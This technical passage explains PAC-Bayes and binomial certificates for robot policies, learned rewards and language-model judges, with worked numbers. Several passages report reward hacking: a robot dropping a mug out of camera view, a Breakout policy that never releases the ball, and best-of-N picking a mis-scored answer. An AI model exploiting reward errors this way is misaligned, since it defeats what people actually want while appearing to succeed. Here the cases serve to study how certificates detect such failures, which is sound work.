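For grasping mugs, the generator produced hollow cylinders. Agarwal and colleagues used the same 500 certifying mugs as Ren and colleagues and certified a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 93.0% for the prior based on demonstrations. As in the earlier work, a network with fixed weights turned ten latent numbers into a grasp, so the cylinders influenced only the choice of those ten numbers.

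### When does splitting the data pay?

An engineer with no demonstrations and no generator can learn the prior from part of the certifying data and compute the bound on the rest. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to Ambroladze and colleagues (2007), who noticed that it doesn't always help. The certificate is valid as long as no data is used both to choose the prior and to compute the bound.

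Suppose an engineer has 500 environments, and the posterior has a measured cost of 0.02 and a divergence of 46 nats from a generic prior. Using all 500 environments for the bound gives 0.159. If the engineer uses 250 to learn a better prior and the divergence drops to 5 nats, the bound on the other 250 is 0.101. But if the divergence from the generic prior is already 5 nats, splitting can't help, because even a divergence of zero would give a bound of 0.078 on half the data, compared with 0.071 on all of it. In this example, an even split can lower the bound only if the original divergence is above 7.7 nats.

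Wu and colleagues tested data splitting on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The bound on the error rate was 45.7% with a generic prior and all the data, and 40.8% when half the data was used to choose the prior.

They did much better by also training a reference classifier on the first half. They then used the second half to bound the reference classifier's error and, separately, the posterior's excess error over it. The reference is a single fixed classifier, so its bound has no KL term. The excess error varies little from image to image because the two classifiers mostly get the same images wrong, and some PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter when the variance is small. This lowered the bound to 19.2%. These networks were much less accurate than the ones behind the 2.8% bound mentioned earlier, so the numbers are useful only for comparing the methods with each other.

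### Can the same data choose the prior and certify the policy?

Dziugaite and Roy show that the prior can depend on the certifying data if it depends on each data point only slightly. They measure this with differential privacy, a concept from research on protecting personal records. A randomised algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one data point changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. If such an algorithm picks the prior $P_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

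$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat C(P)\,\|\,C(P)\big)\le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(4\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 500 environments and $\delta=0.01$, using a differentially private prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$ has the same effect as adding 7 nats to the divergence, or 289 nats with $\varepsilon=1$. Such a prior is worth using only if it reduces the divergence by more than this penalty, which usually requires $\varepsilon$ to be far below 1.

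One way to get a private prior is to draw a single policy from a Gibbs posterior and centre the prior on it. For a loss between 0 and 1, this draw is $2\lambda/N$-differentially private, so with $N=500$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ limits $\lambda$ to 25. At that value, ten extra failures in 500 runs make a policy only 1.6 times less likely to be drawn, compared with 50 times at $\lambda=196$, the best value in the earlier example. With so few environments, a private prior can gain very little from the data. The limit on $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $N$, so the method suits large datasets better.

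Computers also can't draw exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy use an approximation that adds random noise to ordinary gradient-based training, and they prove that the bound still holds, with an extra penalty, if the result is close enough to a truly private draw. They acknowledge that they can't measure how close it is in practice. They never saw a violated bound, but the bounds were so loose that a poor approximation might not have caused a violation. On MNIST, a classifier with a 12% test error had a bound of 21%. When they let the posterior fit the data more closely, the test error fell to 6%, but the bound rose to 65%.

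### Updating in stages

Bayesian learners can process data in batches, using the posterior from one batch as the prior for the next, and get the same result as from one large batch. PAC-Bayes bounds don't normally have this property. If an engineer learns a prior from 400 environments and then certifies a policy on another 100, the bound has only 100 in its denominator. It would be the same if the same prior had been learned from four environments. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a leaky pipeline, because each update discards the information about how much data supported the prior.

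Wu and colleagues fix the leak by rewriting the cost. Let $P_1, P_2, \dots$ be the distributions from successive stages, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1. Then

$$C(P_t)=\big[C(P_t)-\gamma\,C(P_{t-1})\big]+\gamma\,C(P_{t-1}).$$

The engineer bounds the bracket using $P_{t-1}$ as the prior. The last term is the cost of the previous stage's distribution, which the engineer has already bounded in the same way. The advantage is that the bound for each stage can use that stage's batch and all later ones. For example, the first distribution may depend only on the first batch, but it is a posterior relative to the original prior, so a PAC-Bayes bound on it can use the whole dataset.

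Their longest MNIST experiment used eight batches, ranging from 469 to 30,000 images. They trained the first distribution on 469 images and bounded its error at 61.2% using all 60,000. With $\gamma=1/2$, each later stage halved the previous bound and added a new bound on the bracketed term. At the eighth stage, the resulting bound was $0.074+0.5\times0.166$, or about 15.8%, for a classifier with a test error of 9.7%. The divergence between successive distributions fell from about 1,800 nats at the second stage to 18 at the eighth, because little was left to change by then.

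Recursion gave 32.1% with two stages and 20.3% with four, both worse than the 19.2% from splitting with a reference classifier, so it beat splitting only with more than four stages. The bracket also needs a bound that takes advantage of small variance. According to the textbook, the ordinary binary KL bound can't do this, so using it would lose the benefit.

For the bound to be valid, the distribution for each stage can depend only on the batches up to that point, and $\gamma$ only on earlier ones. An engineer who wants to pick $\gamma$ by looking at the final bound can fix a list of values in advance and divide $\delta$ by the length of the list. Retraining the first distribution after seeing the last batch would invalidate the whole chain.

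Wu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but their argument would also apply to policies that succeed or fail in independent environments. The engineer would have to run policies from neighbouring stages in the same environments, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a real robot.

### Is there always a good prior?

Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that there isn't, even for a very simple task. The input is a whole number, and the correct answer is "no" up to some unknown threshold and "yes" above it. A car that brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance follows such a rule. Thresholds are easy to learn. Fewer than 50 labelled examples are enough for any learner that picks a threshold consistent with them to have an error rate below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the inputs are.

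The theorem shows that for any learning algorithm, sample size and number $K$, there is a distribution of inputs and a true threshold for which no prior works. For every prior, there is a probability of at least 1/16 over the sample that either the posterior's KL divergence from the prior exceeds $K$ or the posterior's error rate is above 25%. This holds even for a prior chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

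The difficulty arises, for example, with a learner that puts its threshold exactly at the largest "no" example. If the inputs are spread evenly over $n$ positions, then with $m$ examples the threshold could be in any of roughly $n/m$ places. No prior can give them all much weight, so the divergence is typically around $\ln(n/m)$ or more, which grows without limit as $n$ does. The learner could avoid this by spreading its posterior over the gap between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes", but Livni and Moran show that every such repair fails for some other distribution.

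The order of the choices matters because the distribution is chosen to be hard for a learner that is already fixed, and the prior is chosen last. If the engineer knows the distribution of inputs before designing the learner, the problem disappears. The engineer can then restrict the learner to a list of 20 thresholds, with 5% of the inputs between each and the next, and one of them will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. With a uniform prior over the list, the KL term is at most ln 20, or about 3 nats.

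According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper used a bound far from the tightest available. Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's bound, the binary KL form, can fail. They also acknowledge a more practical limitation, that the sample size their theorem requires grows only as $\log^* n$. This is the number of times one must take the logarithm of $n$ before the result is 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, it is 5 for every $n$ from 65,537 to $2^{65{,}536}$.

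A robot that stores its braking distance as a 32-bit number has $2^{32}$ possible thresholds. With a uniform prior, choosing one gives a KL term of 22 nats, and if the robot makes no errors in 500 independent environments, the certificate bounds its error rate at 5.9%. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that some prior will give a useful bound whenever a type of policy is easy to learn. It doesn't prevent an engineer from certifying this robot or cast doubt on certificates already computed. If a certificate is loose, the policy may still be good, and a better prior may not exist for that learner.

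The theorem also assumes that the prior is independent of all the data the learner used. The engineer could avoid this restriction by splitting the data: learn the threshold from 250 environments, use it as both prior and posterior, and certify it on the other 250. If it made no errors there, the certificate would be 3.2%, regardless of how many thresholds there were to choose from.

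## Can a learned reward be certified?

The certificates for grasping mugs and dodging obstacles rest on losses that an engineer measured. If a robot learns a reward from people and then optimises it, nobody can measure its regret this way, because running the policy 500 times only gives returns under the learned reward, not the true one. People can, however, say which of two behaviours they prefer, and PAC-Bayes can bound how often the learned reward disagrees with them.

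### Certifying a ranking

Suppose an engineer shows people $N$ independent pairs of trajectories and records which one they prefer in each pair. A reward function's loss is 1 on any pair that it ranks the other way and 0 on the rest. With a prior $P_0$ and a posterior $P$ over reward functions instead of policies, the binary KL bound becomes

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(P)\,\|\,e(P)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N},$$

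where $\hat e(P)$ is the share of recorded pairs that rewards drawn from $P$ rank wrongly, and $e(P)$ is the expected share for new pairs. This needs no model of how people choose. With 2,000 comparisons, a KL divergence of 5 nats and 99% confidence, a measured error of 1% gives a certificate of 2.7%.

People sometimes pick the option they like less. If they do so at random with probability $\eta$, a reward that misranks a share $e$ of pairs disagrees with a share

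$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,e$$

of the labels. With $\eta=10\%$ and $e=1\%$, the measured disagreement would be about 10.8% and the certificate 14.8%. An engineer who knows that $\eta$ is exactly 10% can solve for $e$ and get a limit of about 6%, more than twice the limit without noise. If $\eta$ is unknown, 14.8% is still a valid limit on $e$, because random flips only make a mostly correct reward look worse. *LEASE* describes a similar effect for labels that a model generates: *LEASE* (2024) has a bound on the reward model's error that rises with the share of wrong labels.

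Biases that raters share are more dangerous than random errors. If most raters favour longer answers regardless of content, a reward that learns this bias gets an excellent certificate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that a reward can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

The comparisons also have to be independent, and 20 answers from one person are not. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a bound for $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons. More comparisons per rater reduce the noise within each person's answers but not the differences between people. For example, a reward fixed in advance might misrank 5% of pairs for 90% of raters and 55% for the rest. With 100 raters and 20 comparisons each, the measured error could be off by up to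 0.058 under the bound, at 95% confidence. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people would lower this only to 0.055, while spreading the original 2,000 comparisons over 1,000 people would lower it to 0.022.

Researchers have recently applied PAC-Bayes to the reward models used to train language models. *VRM* (2026) bounds the share of misranked pairs for a model that infers hidden qualities of each answer, such as relevance, before scoring it. But the KL term in its theorem sums a divergence over every training pair, so it grows with the amount of data. If the divergence averages half a nat per pair, the bound adds at least 0.5 to the measured error, however many pairs there are.

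### One wrong pair in a hundred

A low ranking error doesn't limit regret, because optimisation favours behaviour whose learned reward is too high. For example, suppose a robot can carry a mug across a room in 200 ways, with true returns spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The learned reward is exactly right for 199 of them, but it assigns a return of 1 to the worst, in which the robot drops the mug where the camera can't see it.

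Of the 19,900 possible pairs, 199 include the dropped mug. The learned reward misranks those and no others, so its error is exactly 1%. A certificate bounding the error at 2.7% would be correct. Yet the policy that maximises this reward drops the mug every time, and its regret is 0.9, the largest possible. Choosing a trajectory at random would give a regret of 0.45.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is of limited help. If there were 20,000 trajectories and the reward still overrated only the worst one, 2,000 comparisons would contain no misranked pair about 82% of the time. In those cases the measured error would be zero, but the optimised policy would still be the worst available.

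### How far may the policy move?

The missing condition is a limit on how far the optimised policy moves from the behaviour that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between the reward model's accuracy on the compared behaviour and its accuracy on the optimised policy's behaviour.

One way to enforce a limit is to have the robot propose $n$ trajectories from the distribution behind the comparisons and carry out the one with the highest learned reward. No trajectory then becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before. Now compare the chosen trajectory with a fresh one from the original distribution. Ignoring ties, the learned reward prefers the chosen one with probability $n/(n+1)$, and it misranks the pair with probability at most $n\,e$. The chosen trajectory is therefore truly better with probability at least

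$$\frac{n}{n+1} - n\,e.$$

| Proposals $n$ | Guaranteed win rate with $e$ at most 2.7% | Actual win rate with the 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 81% |
| 10 | 64% | 86% |
| 40 | none | 80% |
| 200 | none | 36% |

In both columns, considering more proposals eventually makes the results worse. With 200 proposals, one that drops the mug is among them 63% of the time, and the robot picks it whenever it is there.

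A win rate still isn't regret, since the rare losses could be disastrous. To bound regret, the engineer needs to know how large the errors in the reward are. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give the relevant inequality. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce answers that score well under a reward trained on human comparisons. Let $D_\pi$ be the distribution of behaviour under the policy $\pi$, and $D$ the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If $\hat J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the learned reward $\hat r$ and $J^*(\pi)$ its return under the true reward $r^*$, then

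$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J^*(\pi)\big| \le \mathcal C(\pi)\sqrt{L}, \qquad \mathcal C(\pi)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D)}, \qquad L=\mathbb E_D\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ grows quickly when a policy often produces behaviour that was rare in the comparisons. For the robot that always drops the mug, $\mathcal C$ is $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1. The learned reward is wrong by 1 on one trajectory in 200, so $\sqrt L$ is 0.071. Their product is 1, which equals the difference between the learned return of 1 and the true return of 0.

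Applying the inequality to both the optimised policy $\hat\pi$ and the best allowed policy $\pi^*$ gives a bound on regret:

$$J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\hat\pi)\le\big(\mathcal C(\hat\pi)+\mathcal C(\pi^*)\big)\sqrt L.$$

If the engineer allows only policies that choose evenly among 50 of the 200 trajectories, $\mathcal C$ is 2 and the bound is 0.28. The actual regret, compared with the best such policy, is only 0.014, because the robot now drops the mug once in 50 runs. But under this restriction, even the best policy has a return 0.11 below that of the best single trajectory.

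Engineers who train language models usually penalise the KL divergence from the original model instead, which is a weaker restriction. If a policy gives 5% probability to an answer that originally had a probability of one in a million, its KL divergence is only half a nat, but its $\mathcal C$ is 50.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the shift by reweighting the comparisons to resemble the current policy's answers. As with logged demonstrations, reweighting can't supply evidence about behaviour missing from the data. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) bounds how far a policy falls short of a human's in terms of the shift in states, the quality of the preference labels, and the error left after training.

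The remaining obstacle is $L$, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge comparisons usually don't reveal, because it depends on the true reward. If true returns lie between 0 and 1, a learned reward that squares them ranks every pair correctly but still gets most returns wrong. To infer the size of a difference from choices, the engineer needs a model of how often people pick the worse option when the difference is small, and that model is the kind of likelihood that PAC-Bayes had made unnecessary.

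No published PAC-Bayes certificate appears to give a numerical bound on the regret of a policy trained on a learned reward. Tang and colleagues come closest by using PAC-Bayes to bound the error from having finitely many prompts and answers, but their bound on the true objective also includes the reward error, which the engineer can't compute from comparisons. Outside PAC-Bayes, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a sharper regret bound by assuming that people's preferences are usually clear.

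In *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to link a reward model's error to the correctness of the answers it selects. A language model writes $N$ solutions to a maths problem, and the reward model picks one. Their PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the reward model's average error, but their theorem about correct answers requires the error to be small on all $N$ candidates. It also assumes that the errors are independent and average zero. An average error of 0.02 could mean that one solution in 50 has a score that is wrong by 1. A set of 64 candidates would then contain at least one such solution 73% of the time, and if its score is too high, the reward model may well pick it.

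### When a checker knows the answer

The difficulty disappears when a program can check each result. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certified a language model with four billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a program that passed its tests, and 0 otherwise, so a convincing wrong answer would have scored 0.

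Their prior favours models that differ from the original by an update with a short description. With $m$ training problems, $n$ sampled answers to each and an update that takes $C$ bits to write down, the expected accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the 456,285 mathematics problems, with 64 answers to each and 95% confidence, a 5,000-bit update would lower the certified accuracy by 7 percentage points. An ordinary update is far larger, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way, then taught a second copy to imitate it while changing very few numbers. The second copy kept 84–97% of the trained model's accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below its own measured accuracy.

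These certificates cover new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. They hold however much the copy's answers differ from the original model's, because the checker scores whatever answers the final model gives. A reward learned from comparisons, however, has to extrapolate to any answer unlike those that people compared.

### Sampling rewards from preferences

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation accepts the need for a likelihood. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, developed it because their earlier value-at-risk method had to solve a planning problem for every reward it considered. For an Atari game, training a policy for just one reward took more than ten hours. The new method only has to explain why someone preferred trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$, using the Bradley–Terry model:

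$$P(j \text{ preferred to } i \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory, and $\beta$ again sets how reliable the choices are. Brown and Niekum first train a neural network to predict the preferences, then freeze everything except its last layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of 65 learned features. They add up the features along each trajectory once, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. A Markov chain then produces 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes on a laptop.

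One way to bound a policy's return is to run the policy to estimate its total features, then compute its return under every sampled reward. The 5% quantile of these returns is a 95% credible lower bound. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) later trained the features on additional prediction tasks that need no human labels. The paper's stated goal is a bound that holds for the demonstrator's true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. Like the earlier value-at-risk bounds, the quantile achieves this only on average over the prior, and it now also requires the features to be right.

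In the 2019 experiments, Brown and Niekum used 12 demonstrations of each game and labelled every pair according to the true scores. That gives up to 66 comparisons, but at most six pairs can be chosen without reusing a demonstration. If a reward fixed in advance ranks six independent pairs correctly, that shows only that it misranks at most 39% of pairs, with 95% confidence. The posterior is much more informative because it relies on the likelihood and the prior.

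They tested whether the bound could detect reward hacking, in which a policy scores well under the learned reward without doing the task. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. One test policy never released the ball, so the game ran until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps.

| Breakout policy | Mean return under the posterior | 5% quantile | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
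| Barely trained on the true score | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Trained longer on the true score | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the average sampled reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |

The waiting policy has by far the highest mean return, apparently because most of the sampled rewards assign a small positive value to every step of play, which adds up over 99,994 steps. But at least 5% of them penalise waiting, so the quantile correctly ranks the policy last. It also ranks the other policies in the right order.

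The bound was less reliable in other games. In the racing game Enduro, the policy with the highest true score, 569.7, had the lowest 5% quantile. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the policy trained on the average sampled reward had the highest quantile, 61.2, but a true score of 878.7. A policy trained on the true score had a quantile of 9.6 and scored 2,618.5. The Beam Rider result resembles the dropped mug, since the bound favoured policies trained to maximise the learned reward. Brown and Niekum suspect that the frozen features had overfitted the 12 demonstrations. If the features don't distinguish good play from bad, no choice of weights will, and the posterior over the weights doesn't include uncertainty about the features.

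These tests also can't show whether the 95% bounds have 95% coverage. The method fixes the scale of the weights by convention, so a lower bound of 11.6 and a true score of 43.8 are in different units. The evidence for using the quantile as a warning sign is that it caught one deliberately bad policy in one game.

### When the demonstrator is still learning

All these methods assume that people's choices reflect settled preferences. Someone trying out film genres may watch several westerns before discovering that they like thrillers, and a learner that treats every choice as a settled preference will infer that they like westerns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what is rewarding, when the observer sees that person's actions but not the rewards.

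Their weaker assumption is that the demonstrator has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average regret per step goes to zero. The observer can then match the demonstrator with a very simple rule, which is to predict a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's last action and 0 for everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator's total regret over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, the observer's total regret from following these predictions is at most

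$$1+f(T).$$

A demonstrator who loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps therefore limits the observer's loss to 101. With several states, the observer copies the last action taken in each state, and the added 1 becomes the number of states. This is a true regret bound with no prior and no softmax, but it requires knowing $f$ and works only because the observer always copies the demonstrator.

The same assumption doesn't determine the rest of the reward. A demonstrator who always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good. No observer can tell these cases apart, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this to prove that for any method, some demonstrator makes the total error in the predicted rewards grow in proportion to $T$. The same holds for the KL divergence between the softmax policies that the true and predicted rewards imply.

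They get further by assuming a softmax demonstrator whose estimates of the rewards converge to the true values. The observer, who must know the rationality parameter $\beta$, picks the rewards whose softmax matches how often the demonstrator has taken each action. If the demonstrator learns fast enough, the average error in the predicted rewards goes to zero. But the upper bound on this error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so a reliable demonstrator is hard to learn from. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1, after a million steps and with 95% confidence, the part of the bound due to random choices is about 0.05 if $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 10, the demonstrator takes the worse action about once in 22,000 steps, and that part is about 27, which is too large to be useful when the rewards differ by only 1.

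| What the observer wants to limit | No-regret demonstrator | Softmax demonstrator who is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the action that looks best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| KL divergence between softmax policies | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any action's reward | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

With a single state, the guarantee in the bottom right already bounds regret, because the action that looks best can be worse than the best action by at most twice the largest reward error. The conjecture is for a rate that doesn't depend on the rarest action.

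Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that knowing the best action may have little practical use, because an engineer may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment. Copying the last action can't provide such a reward. For example, if the film service drops its thrillers, the observer predicts zero reward for everything that remains.

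## Is it better to test the finished policy?

An engineer can also get a guarantee without a prior, a posterior or a KL divergence by training the policy, freezing it, running it in fresh environments and counting the failures. If the runs are independent, the exact binomial bound limits the failure rate, no matter how the engineer trained the policy.

Suppose the frozen policy fails in 10 of 500 fresh environments. The 99% bound is the failure rate $p$ at which ten or fewer failures would have only a 1% chance:

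$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{500}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{500-i}=0.01.$$

This gives about 4.0%. With the same number of failures and a KL divergence of 5 nats, the PAC-Bayes certificate was 7.1%. Intermediate bounds show where the difference comes from.

| Bound after 10 failures in 500 runs | 99% limit | What the engineer may choose after the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 4.0% | Nothing |
| Chernoff | 4.5% | Nothing |
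| Exact binomial, $\delta$ divided by 148 | 5.6% | One of 148 policies listed in advance |
| PAC-Bayes, KL of 0 | 5.7% | Any posterior (here it equals the prior) |
| PAC-Bayes, KL of 5 nats | 7.1% | Any posterior |

The Chernoff bound is the binary KL bound for one fixed policy, with only $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the numerator. PAC-Bayes adds $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ and the KL divergence. Picking one of 148 equally weighted policies corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats, so the third and fifth rows account for the same amount of choice, and the exact binomial version is clearly tighter. However, that version works only for a list of separate policies, not for a continuous posterior.

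Testing also takes far less computation. It needs one run per environment, whereas the earlier PAC-Bayes certificate needed five million simulated runs to average over the posterior.

### What the looser bound buys

A PAC-Bayes certificate can use the same 500 environments that train the policy, but an engineer who has only those 500 and wants a test must hold some back from training. If the policy fails in 2% of the held-out runs, the exact bound on its failure rate is 5.2% with 250 runs, 6.5% with 150 and 8.1% with 100. Holding out 150 therefore gives a tighter bound than the 7.1% certificate, as long as training on 350 environments instead of 500 doesn't make the policy much worse. On Ren and colleagues' hard pushing task, going from 500 to 2,000 environments hardly changed the actual success rate, so holding some back would probably have done little harm. If a simulator can generate unlimited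 fresh environments, the engineer can train on all 500 and test on new ones.

PAC-Bayes also lets the engineer keep adjusting the posterior on the same environments, whereas a test's guarantee applies only to a policy fixed beforehand. An engineer who tests 20 finished policies on the same 500 environments and keeps the best must divide $\delta$ by 20. If the best policy fails ten times, this raises the bound from 4.0% to 5.0%. As with priors, retraining after seeing the results requires new environments.

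*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train and certify a single policy on all the data. The algorithm trains a policy on a few data points, finds the remaining point on which the policy does worst, adds it to the training set and trains again. In its basic form, it stops once the policy meets the requirement on every remaining point. The policy then depends only on the points the algorithm picked, and the fewer it picked, the tighter the guarantee. Like testing, this method requires independent data.

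### Thirty data points

Holding data back for testing hurts most when there is very little of it, so PAC-Bayes should have the advantage on small datasets. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested this on artificial classification tasks with as few as 30 data points. To compare the bounds at their tightest, they trained a separate learner to minimise each one, using 80,000 practice tasks.

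The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound on held-out data. But the exact binomial bound on held-out data was tighter still, with 12 points for training and 18 for testing. With one error on 18 test points and 90% confidence, the exact bound on the error rate is 20%, while the Chernoff bound is 24%.

However, the learner with the tightest guarantee had roughly double the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes learner that used the same 12 points for its prior, because the PAC-Bayes learner could also learn from the other 18. An engineer who wants few errors would therefore choose the PAC-Bayes learner, unless they also need to prove that the error rate is low.

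Foong and colleagues also prove a limit on the standard PAC-Bayes argument, which can measure the gap between observed and expected cost in many ways, including the binary KL divergence. No choice of measure can give a smaller bound on average than the binary KL bound with $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ removed, which is 6.0% in the running example. When the posterior equals the prior, this limit equals the Chernoff bound, so this kind of proof can never match the exact binomial bound. They leave open whether $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ can be removed and whether a different proof could match the exact bound.

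Neither question appears to have a full answer. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) shows that a broader family of PAC-Bayes bounds is also optimal up to a logarithmic term, but leaves open whether a constant could replace that term. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) avoids the problem by using the reference-classifier method described earlier, which applies the exact binomial bound to the reference classifier and PAC-Bayes only to the excess error.

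The most recent comparison is by Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They certify language models that label other models' answers as safe or unsafe. Their prior favours small changes to an existing model, so they can train and certify on the same examples. On their smallest dataset, with 792 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound was up to 27 percentage points lower than a held-out bound when very few examples were held out. Once they held out about 10%, or 80 examples, the held-out bound was tighter. On a dataset of 28,984 examples, holding out about 1% was enough. They used the Chernoff form of the held-out bound, and the exact form would have been at least as tight.

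Lamb and colleagues still consider PAC-Bayes useful when labelled data are scarce, and for showing which features of a model are associated with a tight guarantee. But a held-out bound is usually tighter. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), which tries to improve PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks, also calls them significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

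### How researchers test imitated policies

For the robot that poured ice, Vincent and colleagues used a refinement of the exact binomial bound. The number of successes is a whole number, so the ordinary bound usually has more than 95% coverage. They added a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the coverage exactly 95% and the bound as tight as possible. But two engineers with identical results can report different bounds. For 4 successes in 50 runs, the lower bound on the success rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 4.0%, and theirs was 3.5%.

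They checked the method on five simulated tasks with some colours changed. For each task, they computed 100 bounds from 40 runs each, and between 90% and 97% of the bounds held. One policy did much worse when the colour of a can changed, while changing the colour of a cube made little difference to another. Because such effects are hard to predict, they recommend testing directly in the new conditions. They also warn against running trials until enough succeed, or testing through sunset while the light changes.

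Fixing the number of runs in advance can waste effort when one policy is obviously better. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) introduces a test called STEP that checks the results after each pair of runs. The evaluator sets a maximum beforehand, and the test spreads the permitted 5% error rate across the points at which it could stop. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 92% of 50 runs and the other in 56%, and STEP needed the first 19 runs of each to detect the difference. In a task with a carrot and a plate, two policies had success rates of 68% and 76%, and STEP couldn't detect a difference after 100 runs each.

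The towel runs used five starting positions, each repeated ten times, so the result is good evidence about those five positions but much weaker evidence about new ones.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend this to runs with partial credit. Their test, N-SCORE, is another version of the gambler's argument. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of runs by

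$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}),$$

where the two scores lie between 0 and 1. The test chooses a new stake $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, for each pair, using only the results of earlier pairs. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. If the stake stayed at 1/2, eight pairs in a row in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails would be enough to declare it better. On five real-robot tasks with a total budget of 500 runs, STEP used 376 runs with yes-or-no scores, and N-SCORE used 286 with partial credit.

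These tests show which policy is better, but they don't give an upper bound on how often the better one fails. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, it takes about 100 real runs to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points, and 57 matched pairs to detect a difference of twenty points. The survey adds that RoboArena, which has compared policies in thousands of runs at seven institutions, reports no confidence intervals.

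Pooling results across tasks can hide a policy's failure on one of them. *Memory Without Curation* pools the runs from all the tasks in a benchmark to get one posterior. If a policy always succeeded at nine tasks and always failed at the tenth, its pooled success rate would still be 90%.

### One failure in a million

A hospital might accept a robot that drops one mug in 25, but not one that drops one patient in 25. If $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the exact bound solves $(1-p)^n=\delta$, so for small $p$ the number of runs needed is about

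$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. The table also shows the runs needed for a PAC-Bayes certificate with a KL divergence of 5 nats.

| Failure rate to certify | Runs without a failure, exact bound | Time at one run a minute | Environments without a failure, PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 8 hours | 1,385 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 32 days | 163,000 |
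| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 8.8 years | 18.7 million |

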